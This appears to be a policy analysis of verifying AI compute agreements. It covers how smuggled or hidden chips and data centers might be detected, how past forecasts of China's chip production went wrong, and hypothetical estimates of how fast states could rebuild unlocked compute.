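Gaps in trade statistics can show where to look. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy nearly 180,000 H100e. But some of it was probably ordinary servers, and customs records often differ for innocent reasons. For example, an importing country may record where goods were made, while the exporting country records their first stop.

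Shipping records are more specific but reveal much less of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, roughly a thousandth of the cost of the smuggled compute in Epoch AI's central estimate. Such records show which routes and companies were involved, but not how many chips were smuggled in total.

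Even a well-documented gap can stay unexplained for years. The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but nobody has publicly established where the company's 50,000 missing chips went. Inspectors could settle such cases by counting the chips in person. Scher and Thiergart note that inspections could start immediately but need access to the data centers, while remote checks need an on-chip mechanism that can prove where the chip is.

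Accounting should work best for new chips, because so few factories make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under it, inspectors would use cameras and spot checks to count components at each stage of production. They would also check that factories dispose of defective parts, because a factory could hide good dies by reporting them as defective. A run of 3,600 wafers with 65 large dies each contains 234,000 dies. If the factory reported a 60% yield when the true figure was 70%, it would hide 23,400 good dies.

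### Chipmaking tools and fabs

Orders for lithography machines give early warning of a rebuild based on domestic production, and one company receives all the orders for EUV machines. An observer would look for a change like the jump in Huawei's equipment purchases between 2022 and 2024. But a company that fears new export controls would also buy early, and a large order is little evidence of whether the buyer plans to make chips with or without locks.

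High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a more specific clue, because few products other than AI chips use much of it. The 7 million stacks that Samsung sent to China in December 2024 would have been hard to mistake for normal trade. They also arrived within weeks, so an observer relying on quarterly accounts would have learned of the shipments too late to stop them. Orders for packaging equipment come earlier than HBM shipments but are more ambiguous, since makers of other advanced processors buy similar machines.

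Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret fab for frontier AI chips now or in the next few years, because such a fab is too large and complex. Even if smaller fabs became useful, they would be easier to find than the data centers that used their chips. Working out what a known fab makes is harder than detecting a secret one. A state that already controls a fab could produce unlocked chips without new construction. The signs would then appear inside the supply chain, as new masks, a redesigned chip, or complaints from phone companies that their orders are late.

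### Power, cooling and satellite images

Data centers are recognizable from the air mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat, and removing it usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious.

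Smaller sites look more ordinary. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels use, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size. They conclude that satellites can reliably find sites down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to hide them. The threshold rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding sites near the upper end would be difficult.

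Electricity records can also point to a hidden data center, because data centers draw steady power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills and the 137 known American cryptocurrency mines can have steady loads too, and inspectors would need the utility's records, which a suspected government might forbid it to share. One estimate, which probably misses some Chinese sites, puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Inspectors could plausibly visit all of these, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW.

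With so many candidate buildings, even a good test produces many false alarms. If an observer checks 20,000 innocent buildings with a method that wrongly flags 1% of them, the result is 200 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real hidden sites.

Orders for transformers and gas turbines can reveal a project before anyone clears the land, because the waiting lists are long. But during a construction boom, hundreds of companies place the same orders. Satellite images also can't show whether chips are locked. More useful signs are a data center missing from the keyholders' register, or one that uses far more power than its registered chips would need.

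### Data centers under the sea

An underwater data center would have no cooling towers for a satellite to see. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could use one for a secret training run on 100,000 H100e. Such a cluster would need 150–200 MW, spread over perhaps 75 to 100 sealed pods. Submarine cables can deliver that much power, and seawater can easily carry away the heat.

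Maintenance is the main obstacle. Unexpected faults interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run about once every three hours. At the same fault rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, six times as large, would stop every half hour. Technicians on land often fix these faults by reseating or cleaning a connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. The state would need a lot of spare equipment and would still lose time.

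Existing underwater data centers are tiny by comparison. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1% of the servers failed, but none had GPUs, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024. An only partly submerged site off Shanghai was drawing 2.3 MW in May 2026.

Teague and colleagues estimated how much a working cluster would warm the water:

temperature rise = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × depth of mixing)

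In very calm water, 150 MW of heat would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when less of the water mixes. Natural variation is about 0.3–0.5°C in the steadier parts of the ocean, so a satellite might detect the warming. In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat until the warming couldn't be distinguished from natural variation.

Listening for the cluster might work slightly better. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone could probably pick them up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so an observer would need sonar images of the seabed to be sure. Both methods would usually require entering the suspected state's territorial waters.

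Construction of an undersea site is much easier to see. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables such a site needs. Most broadcast their positions, and satellites can detect ships that stop. Later repair visits would also attract attention. Teague and colleagues think underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings are more likely hiding places, so an observer with limited resources should probably concentrate on land.

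### Recruitment and insiders

A rebuild needs people as well as equipment, and some of the groups it needs are small. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and suggests that only hundreds are critical to frontier progress. Intelligence agencies could notice if many of those people changed jobs or stopped publishing. Chip engineers are much harder to watch because the relevant hardware companies employ around a million people. A state that only gathers existing chips mostly needs data-center technicians, and hiring them would look normal.

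An insider can reveal a project's purpose, which physical evidence usually can't. People close to the work helped make China's EUV prototype public in December 2025, most of a year after the team had finished it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but flood intelligence services with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. Insiders can be wrong or have reasons to lie, so a single report needs support from other evidence. IFP wants American agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI compute that don't depend on another country's cooperation.

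Several weak signs can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose an observer starts with a 5% probability that a rebuild is under way. A sign that is four times as likely with a rebuild as without one raises the probability to 17%. A second sign of the same strength raises it to 46%, and a third to 77%. But orders for transformers and orders for chillers both rise whenever companies build more data centers, so together they provide little more evidence than either does alone.

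### What a hidden project could achieve

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to estimate how far a state could get with chips that escape a search. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal in which the United States and China move nearly all their chips to data centers both can inspect. A state that cheated on this deal would face much the same problem as one trying to replace locked chips, since it would have to work with compute the other side couldn't control.

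Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, estimates that the two governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centers too big to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Governments can demand records that Epoch AI never saw, so they should find much more than 78%, but nobody has tested whether they could reach 98.5%.

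The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% interval assumes a competent Chinese effort that starts a year before the deal. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the start of 2029, so the interval covers 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median is 1.5 million before allowing for detection, but the hidden project in the story's covert branch has only about 500,000.

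These figures are easy to confuse because the percentages are of different totals. If China had a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5% of its own stock would be 300,000 H100e, and 1.5% of the world's would be 3 million. For comparison, MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under its proposed treaty, but says that nobody really knows.

Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to develop AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage, mainly because of its small share of compute. About half of the 200 million H100e would go to AI research, 200 times as much as the hidden project has. Better algorithms could eventually make up for this gap. By a rough calculation, if the compute needed for a given capability halves every 18 months, the project could match what the open developers could do at the start after about eleven and a half years.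 If it halves every 8 months, that would take five years.

The long delay therefore depends heavily on slow algorithmic progress. In the scenario, governments restrict research into better algorithms, and companies are allowed to advance mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project can't easily copy. The delay also applies only to gaining a decisive advantage. A state with 500,000 H100e would have more than three times what the Grok 4 run needs, so it could reach a modest fixed target within months.

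Critics in the online discussion of the scenario worry that someone will publish an algorithm efficient enough to make small clusters dangerous. The AI Futures Project answers that its plan already tries hard to slow such research. The plan also requires companies to publish their methods, which should reduce the incentive to invent new ones, but one author has conceded that slowing the research would depend mostly on regulation. The critics' objection seems to be the most serious one, since inspectors can't count algorithms as they count chips.

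Another commenter thinks hidden projects are less of a threat than the scenario suggests, because spies would probably find them and most chips would break within about five years. The breakage estimate looks too high, since even if 9% of the chips failed each year, more than 60% would still work after five years.

Other critics doubt that governments would agree on what they had found. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas evidence of dangerous AI would go to experts who often disagree. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that the scenario makes cheating visible and costly, even in its worst case, a secret Chinese program under a hydroelectric dam. But it argues that leaders could explain the evidence away. A keyholder that wanted to avoid a confrontation might also explain away signs of a rebuild.

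A hidden cluster's importance also depends on how much compute everyone else can use. One of the scenario's authors says that 100,000 chips would give little advantage in a world full of AI data centers, but might matter a lot if other countries had dismantled their chip industry. Governance locks could have a similar effect. If they prevented all large training runs on locked chips, a fairly small unlocked cluster might be the only one able to do them.

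### How secrecy slows a rebuild

A state that hides its rebuild has to use smaller sites, and each one needs its own power supply, network and staff. Training across many sites is less efficient than training on one campus. The state can't invite public bids, so it has fewer suppliers and less choice when one fails. It can't advertise for engineers or tell applicants what the job is. Manufacturers won't send technicians to repair equipment they don't know about.

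These losses multiply. In a hypothetical example, an open program gets 20,000 H100e a month and collects the 146,000 it needs for the Grok 4 run in a little over seven months. A secret program has fewer suppliers and gets 5,000 a month. Its scattered sites lower utilization from 40% to 30%, so it needs about 195,000 H100e, which takes more than three years to collect. Slow hiring would delay it further.

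An openly defiant state avoids most of these difficulties. It can build one large campus, take over private data centers and order chips from anyone still willing to sell. Berg and Ho estimate that an American national project could bring forward the growth of training compute by about two years, largely by pooling compute that companies already own. A government could hardly take over that much private compute in secret.

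If a state openly defies the other keyholders, they no longer need to wait for proof. They can cut off chips, tools and spare parts at once, and MIRI's treaty would allow its members to even destroy a violator's AI infrastructure. A state that already has its chips loses little from an embargo, so it can act openly. One that still depends on foreign suppliers might do better to stay secret despite the delays, at least until its most important imports have arrived.

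The time left to respond is

warning time = rebuild time − time until the other keyholders are confident

If a state needs five years to build a chip industry and other states are sure of its purpose after two, they have three years left to respond. But if it can smuggle in enough chips in four months, an investigation as slow as the one into Megaspeed would finish too late to warn them. To detect the faster routes in time, the keyholders would need to check chip records continuously, before they had a reason for suspicion.

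## How earlier forecasts about China turned out

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). By December, other US officials reportedly expected Huawei to make "a few million" of one model, the 910C, in 2026. The House Select Committee on China cited and disputed that estimate in a letter (2025). Epoch AI now estimates about 800,000 Ascends for 2025 and 430,000 910Cs for 2026. By those estimates, the June forecast was about a quarter of the 2025 total, and the December forecast was several times too high.

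The table compares twelve earlier claims about China with what happened, to show how such forecasts tend to go wrong. Any estimate of how long a rebuild would take has to rely on similar forecasts. Some of the claims are targets or statements about the evidence at the time, rather than forecasts. Most of the outcomes for 2025 and 2026 are outside estimates, and 2026 isn't over.

| Who | When | Claim | Outcome | Error |
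|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | About 2020 | State agencies would drop all foreign technology within three years | Nvidia had 95% of China's AI chip sales in 2022 | Expected self-sufficiency too soon |
| US government | October 2022 | Export limits would leave China with Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip | Nvidia legally sold China much better chips for another year | Underrated workarounds |
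| US security experts | Before August 2023 | China lacked the tools for an advanced 7 nm chip | Huawei sold a phone with one | Underrated SMIC |
| Gina Raimondo, US Commerce Secretary | September 2023 | No evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale" | About 20,000 wafers a month by early 2025 | Too low, if taken as a forecast |
| CSIS | Autumn 2023 | SMIC would probably soon have capacity for 35,000 7 nm wafers a month | 20,000 by early 2025, about 45,000 by the end of that year | Too early by a year or more |
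| CNAS | Late 2023 | Smuggling of AI chips was small but would grow | 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 | Right direction, but no figure to score |
| US export control officials | Early 2025 | Chinese AI developers would fall further behind as better chips spread elsewhere | A gap of 3–6 months in June 2025, according to a White House adviser | Not borne out by mid-2025 |
| Kessler | June 2025 | Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 800,000 | Four times too low |
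| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | Huawei would make 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 800,000 | Almost none |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026 | 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, but 1.5 million Ascends in all | Right about HBM, too low for the total |
| Bloomberg's sources | September 2025 | Huawei would make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and use up to 1.6 million dies | 430,000 910Cs and about 3 million dies | Too high for the 910C, too low overall |
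| US officials | December 2025 | Huawei would make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 | 430,000 | Several times too high |

### SMIC's 7 nm chips

The processor in Huawei's 2023 phone surprised American security experts, who thought sanctions had denied China the necessary tools, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’*. But they had good reasons to expect it. Van Gerven pointed out in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* that DUV machines can make 7 nm-class chips and that China had only recently lost access to the equipment. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that SMIC was already selling 14 nm chips in 2019, and that a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of that equipment for 7 nm. By July 2023, Chinese industry executives were commenting publicly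 on reports of the coming phone.

Three weeks after the launch, Raimondo told Congress that the United States had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale" (The Jakarta Post, *No evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes*, 2023). She didn't say how many chips would count. One of CSIS's sources put SMIC's combined capacity for 14 nm and 7 nm that autumn at 35,000 wafers a month, about a third of it for 7 nm. With 550 phone processors on a wafer and a 50% yield, that third would supply about 38 million phones a year. Huawei expected to sell roughly 40 million phones of all kinds in 2023, so SMIC was arguably already producing phone chips at scale.

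CSIS then made the opposite mistake by predicting that production of 7 nm wafers would soon reach 35,000 a month. The forecast relied partly on an estimate of how many lithography machines SMIC would have. SMIC got those machines but lacked American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers, according to CSIS's March 2025 paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. SMIC eventually bought the missing tools from Huawei and two other Chinese chipmakers, which had acquired them legally. The two other chipmakers had told American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chips.

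After that purchase, SMIC aimed to make 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues conservatively expected 45,000, so the target was probably about right. Anyone who had assumed the 2024 tool shortage was permanent would have forecast far too few wafers.

Forecasts of how advanced China's chips could get have been more accurate than forecasts of how many it could make. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* concluded in September 2023 that export controls had limited China's near-term ability to mass-produce cutting-edge chips. Three years later, SMIC's best process is still far behind TSMC's.

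### Comparing dies, chips and H100e

Kessler said Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. He might have meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, but Patel and colleagues thought SMIC alone was making enough dies that year for more than a million chips. Huawei had told customers that it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year and would keep about 100,000 for itself, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report. That 200,000 covers only 910Cs for outside customers. It would be easy to mistake for Huawei's total capacity, but nothing public shows that Kessler's number came from there.

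A better estimate was available before he testified. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025, and TrendForce had noted that this was far above the official figure of 200,000.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 Huawei chips for 2025 matches Epoch AI's estimate, but the two may not be independent because Epoch AI uses some of SemiAnalysis's data. Bloomberg's sources gave about 300,000 910Cs and up to 1 million dies. If Huawei used all the remaining dies for single-die 910Bs, it could have made about 700,000 chips in total. The two totals differ more in computing power (about 555,000 H100e for SemiAnalysis and 367,000 for Bloomberg) than in number of chips, because SemiAnalysis's mix has many more 910Cs.

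Huawei's plan for 2026, as reported by Bloomberg, is even easier to misread, because its total of 1.6 million counts dies, while Epoch AI's similar estimate of 1.5 million for that year counts finished Ascend chips. The planned dies consist of 1.2 million for 600,000 910Cs and 400,000 for 100,000 units of a new four-die chip. The chips Huawei is actually making have two logic dies each, so Epoch AI's estimate amounts to about 3 million dies. Most of these are smaller than the 910C's dies, so the difference in the amount of silicon is less than twofold.

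CSIS wrote in March 2025 that China would have millions of Ascends within a year or two. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and 2026 add up to 2.3 million, so CSIS was right about the number of chips. But those chips provide only about 1.4 million H100e, far less than a reader would have expected if they assumed Ascends were as powerful as Nvidia's chips.

Yield has more than one definition. CSIS's sources rejected the Financial Times' report that 40% of Huawei's AI dies worked and said the true figure was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked at reduced performance. A wafer with 80 dies would have 16 good ones at a 20% yield and 32 at 40%, so using the higher figure would double a forecast of Huawei's output from the same number of wafers.

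### The memory shortage that Huawei partly avoided

SemiAnalysis correctly predicted that HBM would limit Huawei's chip production in 2026. It expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and thought that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Its estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM could support was close to Epoch AI's 240,000, although Huawei is putting that memory into a different chip model.

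Most of the other chips Huawei is making this year use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei built the 950PR around it. Huawei's total for 2026 is about 880,000 H100e, roughly four times what 250,000–300,000 910Cs would provide.

### Why Chinese models stayed close

The October 2022 rule limited both a chip's computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. American officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that fit the limits. Instead, Nvidia slowed the links on finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses and sold them as the A800. The H800 needed only minor changes to the H100. According to CSIS, officials knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working as intended, but they didn't fix it until October 2023.

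DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so its success is weak evidence of what a Chinese developer could do under effective export controls. DeepSeek was still short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

In early 2025, Commerce Department officials still believed that Chinese developers would inevitably become less competitive as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread elsewhere, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. They were right about the hardware gap, but in June 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, estimated that Chinese models were only three to six months behind. A forecast that predicts worse models from fewer chips alone omits better algorithms and distillation, both of which help developers who are behind.

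Some forecasts have also become harder to check. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the controls, notes that some of their supporters now say a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear.

### Where the errors came from

Most forecasts that were too low left out goods China could buy, store or adapt. The American plan to restrict HBM leaked to the press in August 2024, about four months before the rule was announced, and Huawei used the time to stock up. CNAS forecast smuggling more accurately, perhaps because it considered incentives. Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips while they could legally buy A800s and H800s, but much more reason after the United States banned those chips in October 2023.

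Forecasters also assumed that export controls would work as intended. The rule that the United States adopted for SMIC in December 2020 normally blocked only equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly any equipment fits that description, because the same machines also make older chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. Allied countries acted later, and in June and July 2023 China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

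Forecasts that were too high usually expected new Chinese products to replace foreign ones quickly. Around 2020, Chinese leaders ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. Huawei hoped to supply the AI chips, but it lost access to TSMC and couldn't meet the demand. Nvidia had 95% of the Chinese market in 2022, which suggests the switch didn't succeed, although that figure also includes private buyers. CXMT's plan to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 also seems to have been delayed.

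Huawei's own launch dates have been an exception. Neither version of the Ascend 960 has shipped yet, but according to AsiaOne both are now due before the original date, the second in the third quarter of 2027.

Some forecasters also had a policy to defend. Kessler was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, although he warned them against a false sense of security. The estimate of a few million 910Cs reportedly influenced the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. The House committee's chairman, who opposed those sales, doubted that China could make the 910C at scale by itself, "or even at all". Within months, Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR, probably with Chinese logic and memory. These policy interests are a good reason to check how each forecast was made, though they don't prove that anyone distorted a number.

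### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics say the controls pushed China to build what it could no longer buy. The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls failed and sped up Chinese progress, and says that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, now basically admits this. Rhodium Group reports that American policymakers had come to accept that the policy would make China self-reliant sooner.

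CSIS disagrees, at least about AI. Developers everywhere were already trying to use less compute, so the controls didn't give Chinese companies a new reason to economize. CSIS also thinks China might have been ahead of the United States by 2025 if it had been free to buy chips. In 2020 Huawei was about to challenge Nvidia in China with chips made by TSMC, and the sanctions stopped it.

Both sides could be right, because they are partly measuring different things. Controls can reduce a country's compute while increasing the share it makes itself. If China had kept its access to TSMC and foreign HBM, Huawei would probably have sold more AI chips, but SMIC and CXMT would have had less reason to learn to make the parts.

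The effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of policies China already had. The government set up a large chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an industrial priority in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015. SMIC announced its two most advanced factories in 2017. The United States restricted the telecom company ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. After that, chip self-sufficiency became a national security priority as well, and the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its supply chain.

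Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, according to an estimate that CSIS cites from Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School. The October 2022 controls came too late to cause that rise. The earlier sanctions could have contributed, since the share was still small in 2020, six years after the 2014 fund. But most of the sales were of tools for making older kinds of chips, and Chinese factories could generally still buy foreign tools for those. Subsidies or fear of future controls may therefore account for much of the growth.

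Comparing similar products that the controls treated differently would give better evidence. If Chinese suppliers gained share faster in restricted tools than in comparable tools that stayed legal, the controls probably caused some of the gain. Purchasing records could show whether factories switched to Chinese tools before or after they lost access to foreign ones. Researchers could also compare YMTC, which the United States put under a near-total export ban in December 2022, with CXMT, which was still off the Entity List in September 2025. None of these tests would fully isolate the effect of the controls, because companies prepare for controls they expect. YMTC had been preparing for more than three years before its ban.

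If China's progress came mainly from investment that began in 2014, a state without a similar head start would need longer than China did. But if it came mainly from the shock of losing suppliers, a locked-out state might move faster than its earlier record suggests.

### Rules for adjusting a rebuild estimate

Twelve well-known claims are a small and uneven sample, so the numbers in these rules are judgments rather than measured error rates. The rules generally shorten time estimates for gathering chips and lengthen those for building a new industry.

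1. Convert every figure to the same unit before comparing it with another. Check whether it counts dies, finished chips or H100e, whether it includes old stock, and whether it describes capacity or actual output.
2. Estimate stockpiles, smuggling, legal purchases and domestic production separately. Assume that a state which expects a restriction will buy ahead, starting from the first leak.
3. After finding the scarcest component, work out what the state could make with less of it or with a worse substitute. Discount those chips for the work they do badly.
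4. Start the effect of a restriction when deliveries actually stop, and allow for some leakage afterward. Keyholders who enforce their rules better than the United States did would justify a smaller allowance, but not zero.
5. Add one or two years to a producer's own target date for a new kind of chipmaking machine or memory, then allow more time for yield to improve. People close to China's EUV project, for example, expect it to finish about two years after the official target.
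6. For a one-year forecast of output that adds up each source of supply, also try half and double the central figure. If a forecaster gives a single number without a method, try a quarter and four times.
7. Don't speed up an estimate based on China's record just because the state would be desperate. China was already responding to controls for most of that period, so the record includes at least some of the effect of urgency.

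## Working out a rebuild time

To estimate a rebuild time, add up the state's four sources of unlocked chips month by month and check whether it has enough power to run them:

running compute = the lower of (surviving stock + chips bought or smuggled + home output + seized chips made usable, available power / power per H100e)

The rebuild time is the first month in which running compute reaches the target. A fixed target shrinks as algorithms improve, halving every 8 to 18 months at the rates used here. A target of 10% of the world's stock gets no such discount and grows with the stock:

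target after t months = 10% × world stock at the start × (yearly growth)<sup>t/12</sup>

For the fixed target, chips with lower utilization than H100s also need a discount in proportion.

### What to add up

A state's total compute is the sum of what it gets from the four sources, so a state with 45,000 H100e of old chips and 60,000 H100e of smuggled chips has 105,000 H100e. When one step can't start until another finishes, their times are added together. For example, masks can't be made until the design is done, and packaging can't start until the memory is available.

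The state can work on chips and power at the same time. If the chips take 14 months and the power takes 16, the cluster starts after 16 months, not 30. Getting the chips sooner wouldn't make it start any earlier.

A slow step lengthens the rebuild time only if the state can't replace its chips without it. A state that can smuggle enough chips in a year doesn't have to wait five years for a fab, even if it is building one.

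### Shared inputs

The three hypothetical cases below start at the end of 2025, the last date with good estimates of chip stocks, and new chips from abroad come with locks from then on. The target in each case is 150,000 H100e, roughly the size of the Grok 4 training run. Inputs range from low, which is unfavorable to the state, to high, which is favorable.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
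|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months for the compute needed to halve | 18 | 13 | 8 | Sourced |
| Months from delivery to running | 6 | 3 | 1 | Middle sourced, others assumed |
| Chips lost per year | 9% | 3% | 3% | 9% calculated from Meta's faults, 3% assumed |
| IT power per H100e | 1.5 kW | 1.5 kW | 1.5 kW | Sourced, for H100s |
| World stock at the start | 22 million | 22 million | 22 million | Calculated from a source |
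| Yearly growth of the world stock | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | Sourced |

The installation time comes from the cloud company CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. The same article reports that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and suggests it will grow two- to threefold in 2026.

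### A state with a designer and a fab

This state orders its companies to make unlocked chips. The case leaves out old, smuggled and seized chips to test that route alone.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months to first servers | 20 | 9 | 6 | Production time sourced, design time assumed |
| Wafers per month | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Assumed |
| H100e per month | 20,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 | Calculated at 70% die yield and 90% packaging yield |
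| First power | 42 MW after 20 months | 103 MW after 16 months | 239 MW after 8 months | Sourced: Horinger, Abilene, Colossus 2 |
| Power added per month after that | 9 MW | 55 MW | 90 MW | Sourced: the same sites |

With the middle inputs, the first servers arrive in month 9 and start running in month 12. By month 14, the state has installed about 80,000 H100e. Better algorithms have reduced the target to 71,000 by then, so the state has enough chips but not yet enough power. The first 103 MW arrives in month 16 and can run 69,000 H100s. The target has fallen to 64,000 by then, so the rebuild time is 16 months.

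With the high inputs, power again arrives last, and the state needs 8 months to rebuild. With the low inputs, the chips arrive last, and rebuilding takes about 29 months.

The state would not reach the 10% target with the low or middle inputs. At 40,000 H100e a month, it would have installed under half a million after two years, while 10% of the world's stock would be nearly 14 million. With the high inputs, it would still miss the target if the world's stock doubles every year. It would reach the target after about 20 months if the stock grows only 1.5-fold a year and the state builds five campuses at once, each at Colossus 2's pace. Slower growth is plausible because a state that controls a leading fab would be taking chips away from everyone else. But the state would need about 2.2 million stacks of HBM a month, nearly a third of the emergency shipment that Samsung sent to China in December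 2024. South Korea might manage that, but most states with a fab could not.

The United States wouldn't have to wait for its fabs, since its 16 million H100e already exceed both targets. If it got no new chips and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would still hold more than 10% of that stock for about two years.

### China

China starts with a large stock of chips and a working chip industry. The case excludes seized chips because the foreign chips already in China have no locks.

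| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025, H100e | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 2.8 million | Calculated from sources |
| Huawei's output in 2026, H100e | 0.44 million | 0.88 million | 1.76 million | Middle sourced, then halved and doubled |
| Unlocked chips smuggled per year, H100e | 0 | 24,000 | 480,000 | High is the 2025 rate, others assumed |
| Months to gather 150,000 H100e of good chips | 12 | 6 | 3 | Assumed |

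The middle case assumes that Huawei makes 0.9 million H100e in 2027 and about 1 million in 2028. The 2028 figure is Epoch AI's estimate and covers only chips with Chinese HBM.

China's H800s and smuggled chips already exceed the fixed target, so the rebuild time is how long the government takes to collect and connect enough of them. The estimates used here are 3, 6 and 12 months. These are guesses, but Colossus 1 offers some support for six months. According to Epoch AI, it reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024, about four months after work began, and 200,000 in February 2025. It probably passed 150,000 after about seven months.

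China could also leave its existing chips where they are and use only Huawei's new ones. At the 2026 rate, Huawei makes about 73,000 H100e a month. If weak software halves their useful work and installation takes three months, China would also reach the fixed target in six months. It would need about 16 months if it used only chips with Chinese HBM. The 16-month figure may be too low, because *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November.

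The result is very different for the 10% target, which China never reaches in the middle case. It starts with 8.6% of the world's stock, and its share falls to 5% after one year and 1.3% after three. With the high inputs, it starts at nearly 13% but drops below 10% after about 17 months. Epoch AI's optimistic estimate that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 wouldn't change this. Even if the world's stock only doubled each year, 10% of it would be about 70 million H100e by the end of 2030.

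China starts so close to the 10% target that small differences in counting matter. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips it made itself. An analyst who used that figure would conclude that China had already met the target.

### A rich state with power but no chip industry

This state resembles one of the Gulf monarchies. It has electricity and buildings ready, so power isn't a limit, and it makes no chips.

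| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked stock at the start, H100e | 0 | 45,000 | 250,000 | First phases planned in Saudi Arabia and the UAE |
| Bought or smuggled per month, H100e | 2,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | High is China's 2025 rate, others assumed |
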